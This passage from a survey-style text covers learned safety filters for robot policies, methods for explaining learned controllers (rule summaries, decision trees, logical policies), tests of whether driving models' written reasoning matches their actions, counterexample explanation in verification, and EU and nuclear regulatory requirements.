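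The classical calculation needs known equations of motion and a fixed definition of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate this value from camera images and a written rule, such as avoiding a particular object. When the policy's action scores too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the one closest to the original action that scores high enough. The filter reduced violations and partly generalised to rules not seen in training, but it can't guarantee that the robot will follow a rule because the estimate is learned.

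### Filters on vision–language–action models

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a barrier filter called AEGIS to such a policy. A vision–language model first identifies the most dangerous obstacle. AEGIS then encloses this obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and adjusts the policy's actions to keep the two apart. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided that the model has assessed the scene correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose both objects. If the model identifies the wrong obstacle, the proof does not rule out a collision with the most dangerous one.

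In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) compared AEGIS with the unfiltered policy π0.5 and with their own method, which applies constraints while the policy generates its actions. They tested all three on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. In the eight scenarios of its "Object" group, the unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 23% of runs on average, AEGIS in 75% and the new method in 84%. Task success also rose, from 54% for the unfiltered policy to 80% for AEGIS and 86% for the new method. The new method was safer than AEGIS, but its runs were longer, averaging about 306 steps compared with 201.

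AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested what happens when the obstacle moves. Their filter, KNOWS, tracks objects at every step. It uses the policy's attention, a measure of which parts of the image the network is using, to identify the object the robot is trying to touch, and treats the rest as obstacles. They compared KNOWS with a filter that, like AEGIS, fixes the obstacle's position at the start, and averaged the results over four groups of tasks.

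| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle near the target | Completed without collision | Collisions, moving obstacle | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle fixed at the start | 18% | 63% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 24% | 60% | 27% | 56% |

With a moving obstacle, the fixed filter was hardly better than no filter. KNOWS still let the robot collide in more than a quarter of runs. It protects only the gripper, so the elbow can hit things. Park and colleagues describe its margin as a practical measure rather than a formal guarantee. If the filter finds no safe action, it stops the robot.

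KNOWS takes 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 available when a robot receives 20 commands a second. The policy takes about another 30 milliseconds per step, so the robot keeps up only if the two programs run at the same time. In the test, they ran on separate graphics processors.

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole short movement at once. The robot's policy already contains a network that predicts video, and the method uses it to predict the result of the next 16 commands. A small network called Safe-Guard then estimates the risk. If the risk is too high, the robot backs up and tries again. In simulation, it stops after three rejections in a row. The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that otherwise takes 92.

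In 400 simulated trials on tasks from Safe-Guard's training, its check reduced the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. On four unfamiliar tasks, the share fell less, from 29.8% to 17.3%. On a real robot arm, in situations set up to be hazardous, the number of runs with a hazard fell from 43 to 6 out of 60. In a separate test on five ordinary tasks, the success rate was 74.0% with the check and 75.5% without it.

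Part of this benefit could arise because a robot that retreats often has fewer chances to cause harm. To test this, Shan and colleagues also rejected movements at random, as often as Safe-Guard did. In a smaller set of trials with varied scenes, random rejection reduced the share of hazardous trials from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard reduced it to 10.0%.

General-purpose models did worse than Safe-Guard at recognising the hazards. On 300 test questions, Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, GPT-6-Astra 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%, averaging accuracy on hazardous and safe movements. Safe-Guard had trained on thousands of similar cases, while the others had been given none. With richer inputs and an example of each type of hazard, the best general-purpose model reached 81.0%.

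The researchers also tried a conventional collision check that used the exact shape and position of everything in the scene. It reduced the number of trials with unwanted contacts from 52 to 11. It prevented few drops and slips, because exact geometry can show that the gripper will miss the shelf but not that a cup is about to slide out of the gripper. The number of trials in which an object fell or slipped went from 56 to 49 with the collision check and to 25 with Safe-Guard.

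## Can a learned controller be described in relations?

A network that turns camera images into motor commands has no stored rule about blocks, so a program has no rule to trace when someone asks why the arm moved. Researchers have tried three ways of describing such a controller in relations. Each needs a vocabulary, which people usually supply. The approaches differ in how they link the description to the decision, and therefore in whether their explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe what produced the decision, or only plausible.

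| Approach | Where the relations come from | What ties the description to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a finished controller | Tests that programmers write, such as "is the gripper empty?" | It matches the actions on record |
| Build the controller from readable parts | Objects and relations that designers choose | The readable version is what runs the robot |
| Let a language model write the explanation | The robot's stored facts, or the model's own words | Nothing, unless someone restricts or tests the model |

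### Summarising what a controller does

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe a finished controller by observing its behaviour. Programmers supply predicates, each with a phrase and a small test for whether it is true in a given state. The robot records its states and actions and translates the states into predicates. To answer "when do you do X?", it looks for a short description that covers every state in which it did X and none in which it did something else.

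Suppose a network controls the block-stacking arm and programmers have written three predicates. They record the arm many times, ending each recording when the arm has put the ball on the orange block.

| Row | Gripper empty? | Orange block clear? | Person nearby? | What the arm did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Picked up the blue block |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Picked up the ball |
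| 3 | No | Yes | No | Put down what it held |
| 4 | No | No | No | Never occurred |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Waited |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waited |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Waited |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | Never occurred |

To answer the question "When do you wait?", the program merges rows 5 and 6 into "the gripper is empty and a person is nearby", because they differ only in whether the orange block is clear. Row 8 never occurred, so the program can count it as waiting and merge it with row 7 into "the gripper is full and a person is nearby". These descriptions differ only in whether the gripper is full, so the program combines them into "a person is nearby". Engineers simplify digital circuits in the same way.

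Suppose someone asks "why didn't you pick up the ball?" when the arm is in row 6. The program first describes when the arm does pick up the ball, which is row 2. It cannot leave any of that row's three answers out of the description, because changing any one of them leads to a row with a different action. It then compares row 2 with the present state and replies, "I pick up the ball when my gripper is empty, the orange block is clear and nobody is nearby. Somebody is nearby."

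Hayes and Shah applied their algorithms to controllers that use hand-written conditions, learned tables of values or deep networks. The method works for all three because it doesn't rely on the controller's internal workings. They present the answers as a way for non-experts to find faults.

That is also its weakness. A reader could take "I wait when a person is nearby" as a guarantee, even though it covers row 8, which nobody has seen. The predicates can also be too coarse. If the recording had continued after the arm finished, row 1 would contain two actions, picking up the blue block and stopping, and no combination of the three predicates could separate them. Somebody would have to think of adding a predicate such as "the blue block is on the orange one".

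The description may also name the wrong cause. If people always switch on a lamp when they come in, the network may be responding to the lamp rather than the person, and the record would look the same. The description is then accurate about what the arm did, but only plausible as an explanation of why. Testing this would require someone to come in without switching on the lamp.

### Extracting a tree from a network

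Another option is to replace the network with something readable. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network:

1. Let the network control the system, and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Train a decision tree on this record.
3. Let the tree take control, and label each state it reaches with the action the network would have chosen.
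4. Add these examples to the record, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step is needed because an imperfect tree reaches states that the network never visited. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake does more harm. The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the network's estimate of the value of state s minus its estimate of the value after the worst action there. In the video game Pong, a state gets much more weight when the ball is about to pass the paddle than when it is far away.

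| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 (the maximum) | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 (the maximum) | 250 | 31 |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 200 (the maximum) | 200 | 3 |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

These scores do not show that the trees make the same decisions as the networks. Bastani and colleagues give no rate of agreement, and an example in their theory shows that agreement and performance can differ widely. In a version with numbers filled in, a corridor has a prize of 30 behind a side door near its left end and a prize of 29.5 at its right end. The network walks left and takes the side door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network in nine of the ten states it visits, but misses the door and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right agrees in only one state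 out of ten but earns 29.5.

If the tree controls the robot, disagreement with the network doesn't make the explanation false, because the path through the tree produced the action. But when the network controls the robot and the tree only explains it, the explanation can be false wherever the two disagree. The rules that Sridharan's robot learns alongside its image network have the same limitation.

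Faults don't carry over reliably either. When Bastani and colleagues checked their tree for simplified Pong, they found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, though the original network handled that case correctly. They fixed the tree by adding a rule at the top, then proved in under five seconds that it never loses. The proof covers only the tree. VIPER was built for such proofs, when tools for checking networks directly were much slower than they are now.

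A tree with hundreds of nodes is also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace which tests led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

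A tree's vocabulary also adds to its size. VIPER's trees for Pong compare one number at a time with a threshold, for example whether the ball's height is below 80. They can't test directly whether the ball is higher than the paddle, because the right threshold depends on where the paddle is, so they have to approximate the comparison with many small steps. If the designer supplies the difference in height as an input, one test is enough.

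### Policies made of rules and relations

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, put relations into the policy itself. Their system, NUDGE, chooses actions with weighted logical rules about objects. In one game, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, and one of its rules is:

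right(agent) ← type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)

Under one rule, the agent goes right if it has no key and the key is to its right. This rule resembles an axiom from Sridharan's robot, but here every condition has a probability and every rule has a learned weight, so several rules can compete to determine the next action.

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so NUDGE uses a trained network to guide the search. It starts with simple rules, adds one condition at a time and keeps the rules whose choices are closest to the network's. It then tunes their weights by playing the game. This tuning rewards a high score rather than agreement with the network, so the finished rules describe NUDGE's own agent and explain little about the network that guided the search.

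In three games that need some reasoning, NUDGE matched or beat agents controlled by networks. The researchers then changed the games without retraining the agents. With five enemies in a level instead of one, NUDGE scored 3.6 and the network −20.9, close to the −22.5 of random play. In a game about eating smaller fish and dodging bigger ones, they made colour matter instead of size. NUDGE scored 3.3 and the network −0.4, but the researchers had first replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in NUDGE's rules by hand. The second result shows that the rules are easy to edit, but it isn't evidence that they generalise.

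The rules alone don't fully describe the policy, because it also depends on their weights. In a game about keys and chests, the weighted rules scored 5.7, but the same rules with all weights set to 1 scored 0.5, no better than random play. The rules also contain no purposes. The researchers labelled some of them for clarity, such as "right, to key", but that rule's only conditions are that the agent has no key and that the key is to its right. An explanation that cites those two conditions is faithful if the rule decided the action, but "I wanted the key" adds the researchers' interpretation.

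*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) combines relations with VIPER in agents called SCoBots. A first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. A second stage applies functions that people chose in advance, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small network learns to act on the results, and VIPER turns that network into a tree. In one example from a skiing game, the tree steers right because the signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

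Across nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as deep networks that worked from the screen image. When people removed irrelevant concepts and sometimes added rewards, SCoBots scored 17.5 to the networks' 16.4 in Pong and 2,411 to 837 in Seaquest, but 69 to 90 in Boxing. SCoBots had an advantage in this comparison because they received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory.

Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games and the networks in only one. A network can compute the distance between two positions internally, but a tree needs that distance as an input.

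### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A sensible player moves up when the ball is above its paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an agent that played well, they found that the agent based its decision on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

This worked because the opponent is a simple program that follows the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

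To test this reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the normal game. Maps of which parts of the image influenced those networks had looked reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects a SCoBots agent could use, and the resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

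A summary built from recorded behaviour could easily have missed the problem. If its only relevant predicate had been "the ball is above my paddle", it would have reported that the agent moves up when the ball is above its paddle, which would have been right nearly all the time. The tree revealed the dependence because it contained the tests that the agent used. Making the opponent invisible then confirmed the dependence and showed that the deep networks had a similar weakness, even though nobody could read how they chose their actions.

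The case also depended on a vocabulary of relations that included the distance between the paddles. If the vocabulary leaves out something that matters, such as the grease on a slippery cup, the tree will test something correlated with it instead, and a reader may not notice. The tree is also faithful only to what happens after the robot has recognised the relations. Like belief tracing, it cannot explain how the robot recognised them in an image.

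### Facts from an ontology, wording from a language model

Relational explanations tend to be stiff and long, and language models can make them easier to follow. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, restrict the model to rewording facts from an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations together with stored facts. Their robot arm and a human worker inspect trays of computer drive cases, and the robot explains how one run compared with another. It does so in four steps:

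1. It computes three properties of each run: the total time, the number of inspections and the "cost", which is how often the robot was unsure and left a case for the human.
2. It stores these as facts. Logical rules then compare the runs and label each one typical or atypical.
3. An existing algorithm called ACXON selects the facts about two runs, at one of three levels of detail, and strings them together as text.
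4. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b, rewrites the text. Its instructions are to make it shorter and easier while keeping the meaning.

The labels in the second step come from the robot's own experience. For each property, the program finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the runs, here 13 out of 18. A run is typical only if all three of its values are in range.

In the published example, ACXON's text begins by stating that plan X "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than" plan Y. The language model turns the full text into four short sentences: X is cheaper, faster, shorter and better; X took 28.20 time units and 12 tasks, at a cost of 0; Y took 40.35 time units and 18 tasks, at a cost of 3; and X is typical while Y is not. All the figures are correct.

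The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person, which gave 153 pairs to compare. The table shows averages before and after the language model rewrote the text. Higher reading-ease scores mean easier text.

| Level of detail | Words | Reading ease | Similarity to the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 → 19 | 87 → 86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 → 105 | 68 → 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 → 132 | 48 → 85 | 0.79 |

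At the highest level of detail, the original text would take about twelve minutes to listen to, compared with less than one for the new version. One rewritten explanation, however, was 941 words long and harder to read than the original.

The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the measure counts words and ignores their order. "X is cheaper than Y" and "Y is cheaper than X" would match perfectly. The measure can show that two texts are about the same things, but not that the second is true. A stricter test could check each figure and comparison in the new text against its stored fact.

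Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared their explanations with ACXON's raw text, not with explanations from an ungrounded language model. The experiment therefore shows that the rewriting makes the text shorter and usually clearer, but it doesn't measure how many invented details the ontology prevents. An ungrounded model might produce the explanation that run Y was slow because the drive cases were dirty. The grounded model could add that too, but anyone with access to the stored facts could see that none of them supports it.

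These explanations also describe how two finished runs differ, not why the controller did something. To explain that, the stored facts would have to include the controller's reasons, as a BDI agent's records do.

### When the controller writes its own reasons

Some vision–language–action models generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. For example, a self-driving car's model might output "A fallen tree blocks the lane and the next lane is clear, so I will change lanes." This text may not give the actual reason for the movement, even though the same model produces both.

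Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. If the car's reasoning is faithful, removing the tree from the scene should make the car stay in its lane, and overwriting "keep the lane" with "turn right" should make it turn right.

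Tests that overwrite the reasoning are often impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues check consistency instead. They check whether the description fits the image, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, whether the planned path fits the decision, and whether it fits the justification. They prove that a faithful model would pass all five checks if the checks were perfect. However, a model can also pass them all while choosing its path by some other process, in which case its stated reasoning only rationalises the choice.

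They trained one driving model in several ways and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Then rewards for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Then rewards for reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Then rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 |

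Even the most consistent version failed at least one check in almost four scenes out of ten. The gain from the consistency reward may also be somewhat overstated, because Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the examples used to train the reward on consistency and graded the results. On a sample of traces, however, it agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

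In a harder test, the researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. The 1.6-fold improvement reported in the paper is a difference of about two scenes, five against three. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. A version trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

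Training a model to drive can also weaken its causal reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) compares driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from, and finds that the driving versions score 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect. The size of the drop depended on which rewards the training used.

### Editing the reasoning

The more direct test is to change the words and see whether the movement changes. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this test and also measured how well the words matched the actions, and the two tests gave sharply different results. Of the three models tested, ORION's reasoning matched its actions best, but editing that reasoning had no real effect on how it drove. Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower for matching, yet its reasoning strongly influenced its path, and the strength of that influence depended on how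 visually prominent the relevant objects were.

This is the group's most important result for anyone who has to rely on such explanations. ORION's explanations look better but are worse evidence of why it acted. Alpamayo's reasoning does affect the path, but the cyclist case shows that it can still be inaccurate. A reader needs an explanation that is both true of the scene and connected to the action, and none of these models reliably provides one.

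Only some model designs allow such a test. AutoVLA, another driving model, writes the text first and then generates its path one piece at a time from everything before it, so an edit to the text becomes part of the input for the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) inserts mistakes into the reasoning of four models, negates it, or swaps it for other reasoning. It excludes three more models because their design doesn't allow the relevant part of the reasoning to be edited separately.

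Robots that handle objects have had similar tests. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which researchers corrupted the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model for tabletop tasks. The model's actions were sensitive to which objects the text named, but not to the order of the steps or to spatial terms. If such a robot wrote "the orange block is below the blue block, so I will move the blue one first", the words "orange block" and "blue block" might affect what it did, but "below" and "first" probably would not. In a similar answer from Sridharan's robot, "below" is the fact that rules out the alternative.

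Engineers can make the action fit the description instead of looking for a better description. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the gap between a robot's written plan and what its movements bring about. Its method considers several candidate actions and selects those that follow the plan. The plan is then a reason for the movement, because the robot rejects movements that don't fit it. Like the filters for unsafe actions, this method depends on good predictions, and it doesn't ensure that the plan is good.

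## How do explanation and verification support each other?

A robot whose movements match its stated plan may still be following a bad plan. A model checker can check whether the plan breaks a rule and produce a counterexample if it does. Engineers then need an explanation of what went wrong in the counterexample. Explanations can also help with verification, because a robot's reason for refusing an instruction can show whether a safety rule works.

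### From a failed check to two facts

Suppose the block scene lacks the axiom about objects below others, and a model checker returns this run.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | Blue on orange, ball on table |
| 1 | Pick up ball | Gripper holds ball |
| 2 | Put ball on blue | Ball on blue, blue on orange |
| 3 | Pick up ball | Gripper holds ball |
| 4 | Put ball on table | Same as step 0 |
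| 5 | Pick up orange | Gripper holds orange, blue still on orange |

The run breaks the rule that the gripper never holds an object with another on top. Seven yes-or-no facts describe each state, three about what the gripper holds and four about what rests on which block. The six states therefore contain 42 facts, most of them irrelevant.

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines two ways to shorten such a list. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the violation, whatever the other facts are. A minimal change is a set of facts that, if changed, would remove the violation. Neither set may include unnecessary facts.

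A program can find a sufficient reason by going through the 42 facts one at a time. It lets each fact vary and permanently drops it if the remaining fixed facts still guarantee the violation. Two facts from step 5 remain: the gripper holds the orange block, and the blue block is on the orange one. Changing either removes the violation, so there are two minimal changes. The arm could leave the orange block alone, or the blue block could be somewhere else, as in the arm's correct plan.

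A minimal change that makes a run meet its requirements may still alter more facts than necessary. In an example from Fionda and colleagues, a delivery robot must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. In a run with two time steps, it receives a request at each step, has a low battery at the second, and never delivers or charges. In one of their minimal changes, the robot delivers at the first step, the second request never arrives, and the battery is not low. This change counts as minimal because all three of its alterations are needed for it to work, even though a different change would need only two, a delivery at the second step and a battery that is not low. The three-part change is poor advice, since a robot can't stop customers from making requests.

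The low battery at the second step is a sufficient reason, because the run ends before the robot could charge. An engineer who reads this explanation should check whether the robot failed to charge or the recording stopped too soon.

The two facts about the blocks show what was wrong at step 5, but not which actions led there. Deleting actions one at a time doesn't help, because without step 1, for example, the arm has no ball to put down at step 2. The program has to delete steps 1 to 4 in pairs, or search for the shortest run from the start. The two facts also don't show that an axiom is missing. An engineer has to infer that from the model allowing the last action.

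### When one run is not enough

A single run can't show that a robot breaks a rule about probability. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) considers a warehouse robot whose probability of entering a zone reserved for people should be at most 0.3. The counterexample is a part of the robot's model, covering six squares of the floor, in which this probability is above 0.3.

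The method looks for the counterexample and its description together, using as few sentences as possible. One sentence per square would give six sentences, but the method needs only four: the robot moves south when it is north of the pick-up area, moves east when it is west of that area, moves north when it is inside the area, and stops in the human zone. The description of moving south covers three squares.

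The description is short, but it leaves out the cause. The human zone is directly east of the pick-up area, and none of the three moves leads into it. The robot must therefore end up there when a movement goes wrong, and the description includes neither these errors nor their probability.

A description in sentences may be easier to use than a model checker's raw output. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at Bosch, all 13 participants agreed at least somewhat that explanations of counterexamples could save time, though this was their opinion rather than a measured saving.

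A language model can also use the explanation to repair its own plan. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a system that returns a rejected plan with a report on the step that failed, the rule it broke, the reason, the objects involved and a possible correction. For the block scene, the report might identify lifting the orange block as the failed step, give the blue block on top of it as the reason, and suggest moving the blue block first. If the language model can't find a safe plan, it must abort the task. A repaired plan that passes the check may still be unsafe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that the check may rely on outdated perception or an incomplete set of relations.

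### When no controller can obey the rules

Sometimes the fault is in the specification itself. Engineers can have a program build a controller directly from a specification written in temporal logic, which is called synthesis. Synthesis fails if no controller can meet the specification, and a bare failure message doesn't help the person who has to fix the specification.

Raman and Kress-Gazit distinguish two ways a specification can fail in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*. An unsatisfiable specification cannot be met under any circumstances, for example if the robot must keep visiting the porch but must never enter it. An unrealizable specification can be met in some circumstances, but the robot's surroundings can prevent it.

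Their example of the second kind is a robot in a house. It starts on the deck and has four rules:

1. Keep returning to the porch.
2. Do not enter the kitchen while sensing a person.
3. Do not enter the living room while sensing a fire.
4. Keep the radio off.

The specification also assumes that the robot never senses a person and a fire at the same time. The robot may never reach the porch, even though each rule looks harmless and two routes lead there, one through the kitchen and one through the bedroom and living room.

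| Robot's position | What it senses | Room it may not enter | Other room it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck | A person | Kitchen | Bedroom |
| Bedroom | A fire | Living room | Deck |

If the person and the fire keep alternating, the robot can only go back and forth between the deck and the bedroom. To make this clear, the researchers turned it into a game in which the user moves the robot and the program chooses what the robot senses. After two moves, the robot is back on the deck, and the user can see that it is trapped.

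The later paper *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) narrows the explanation to the rules that cause the conflict. Its algorithm removes one safety rule at a time and tries synthesis again. Without the radio rule, the task is still impossible, so that rule is irrelevant. Without the kitchen rule, the robot can always take the first route, and without the living-room rule, it can always take the second. The explanation therefore consists of the kitchen and living-room rules and the goal of visiting the porch.

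This is the same procedure that reduced the 42 facts to two, and it has the same limitation. It finds a conflict with no unnecessary parts, but there may be others, and which one it finds can depend on the order in which it removes the rules. It also has to repeat the synthesis for every rule. A quicker method uses a logic solver that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, but it can give a misleading answer. In one example, a robot must reach a goal at the far end of a hallway without passing through a certain area while it senses a person. If the solver looks only eight steps ahead, it attributes the conflict to the floor plan, because the robot couldn't reach the goal in eight steps anyway. With nine or more steps, it identifies the rule about people as the cause.

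Once the engineer knows the conflict, they can change a rule or add an assumption. For example, a person and a fire are unlikely to keep taking turns for ever, so the engineer can assume that people always leave the kitchen area eventually. The robot can then wait on the deck until the way is clear. But if the assumptions contradict each other, any controller meets the specification, including one that leaves the robot standing still for ever. The researchers' tool therefore warns users when it has produced such a trivial controller.

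All this feedback refers to sentences in a restricted form of English. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues) extends the approach to natural-language commands, so that people without training can find out why a robot can't carry out a task.

### Goals that exclude each other

A robot may also lack the time or fuel to achieve everything. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (2020), Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues answer "why doesn't the plan achieve this goal?" by listing what the robot would have to give up to achieve it.

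In the main example, two trucks have to deliver three packages, but one truck has no fuel and the other has 13 units. If someone asks why the plan does not deliver the first package, the answer is that delivering it would leave too little fuel to deliver both of the others. With 16 units, there would be enough fuel to deliver all three.

This approach goes further than Fox and colleagues' comparison of two plans for their rovers. A single alternative plan may be bad for reasons unrelated to the question. Eifler and colleagues instead look for what all plans that achieve the goal share. Their explanation about the packages therefore depends on a program proving that no possible plan delivers all three with 13 units of fuel.

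One of their algorithms starts with the full set of goals and uses a planner to check whether they are achievable together. If not, it tries every set with one goal fewer, and so on. A set is a minimal conflict if the robot can't achieve all the goals in it but could after dropping any one of them. The number of sets can double with each added goal. In tests on 1,517 planning tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes each, the best version found all the conflicts in 1,026 tasks when the robot's budget was a quarter of the cost of the cheapest known plan for all the goals. When the budget was three quarters of that cost, plans could be longer and the search was harder, and the best version finished 580 tasks.

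An answer of this kind can mislead if it leaves out the budget. In one test, a robot's goal is to build a tower of five blocks, with *a* on *e*, *e* on *b*, *b* on *d* and *d* on *c*, but the researchers gave it only three quarters of the budget needed to build the whole tower. Asked why it doesn't put *a* on *e*, the robot replies that it could not then put *d* on *c* and *e* on *b*. A listener would probably conclude that the tower is physically impossible, although the robot could build it with the full budget.

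*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that translates everyday questions into formal ones and the formal answers back into ordinary language. A parent who wants to cook dinner and take the children to a match, but has time for only one, can ask "how can I find time to cook dinner?" and learn that they would have to miss the match. The planner works out the conflict, not the language model, but the language model can still mistranslate the question. In a sample of 100 questions from a user study, it translated 91 correctly.

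### A question as a test

The nuclear-store design by Luckcuck and colleagues uses a request for an explanation as a test, whereas in the examples so far a failed check leads to an explanation. The design's main component, the Central Executive, consists of the BDI agent and a separate program called the Explainer. All of the robot's information passes through the Central Executive or is copied to it, so that the Explainer has what it needs to answer requests.

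The rover in their example patrols a store of radioactive waste in steel drums. It measures radiation at a series of waypoints, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. When the inspector asks "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", the following happens:

1. The Explainer turns the question into the instruction "go to Waypoint X" and marks it as a dry run, so the rover stays where it is.
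2. The agent looks for a plan that would carry out the instruction and checks the plan's conditions against its beliefs.
3. One condition fails, because the agent's map shows that Waypoint X is too close to a drum.
4. The Explainer reports this reason to the inspector.

The rover's reason for refusing makes this a better test than a refusal alone. If the rover had replied that its battery was too low, a test that recorded only refusals would have counted that as a pass, but the inspector would know from the reason that the distance rule remained untested. If the agent had instead found a plan it could carry out, the inspector would have discovered a fault without putting the rover near a drum.

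Luckcuck and colleagues suggest asking such questions about each safety property in simulation, before engineers connect the agent to a robot. They had not yet done this, and most agents would need changes to try out an instruction without acting on it.

Each correct refusal covers one waypoint and one set of beliefs. If the store has 40 waypoints and ten yes-or-no beliefs could affect the decision, there are 40 × 2¹⁰ = 40,960 cases. An inspector can't ask about them all, but the model checker AJPF could check in every case that the agent never intends to go to a waypoint it believes is too close to a drum.

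The proof concerns the agent's beliefs, so it would hold even if the map showed a drum in the wrong place. Questioning the rover can help reveal such a mistake, because its answer cites the map and an inspector who can see the drums may notice the error. Luckcuck and colleagues also propose translating the proved properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can check whether these are the right properties.

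A true explanation doesn't show that a decision was safe. In another of their examples, the rover goes to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B and explains that it detected an obstacle on the way to B. Suppose Waypoint C is too close to a drum and the programmer forgot to include the distance condition in the plan for going there. The explanation would still be accurate, but it wouldn't mention the drum, because the drum played no part in the decision. The inspector would have to ask a different question or check the property directly.

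### What standards and regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators want both explanation and verification. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, principles written with members of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation call for autonomous components to be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". Other documents focus on one or the other. The British standard BS 8611, on the ethical design of robots, treats loss of trust as a hazard and suggests using explanations to restore it. The IEEE's draft transparency standard, which has levels for why-questions and what-if questions, also focuses on explanation.

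How much verification a robot needs depends on who makes its decisions. At the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor, a team of five operates a two-armed machine by remote control. In *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) list physical tests, simulation, formal verification and the operators' own opinions among the ways to assess such a machine. They argue that a robot that makes its own decisions needs much stronger verification, because no human is there to take over difficult decisions.

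The European Union's AI Act requires records that could support explanations. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026), Temel reads four of its articles as follows:

| Article | What it requires of high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 12 | Logs that make it possible to trace how the system worked |
| 13 | Enough transparency for users to interpret its output |
| 14 | Operators who can understand the output and override it |
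| 19 | Keeping the logs for six months |

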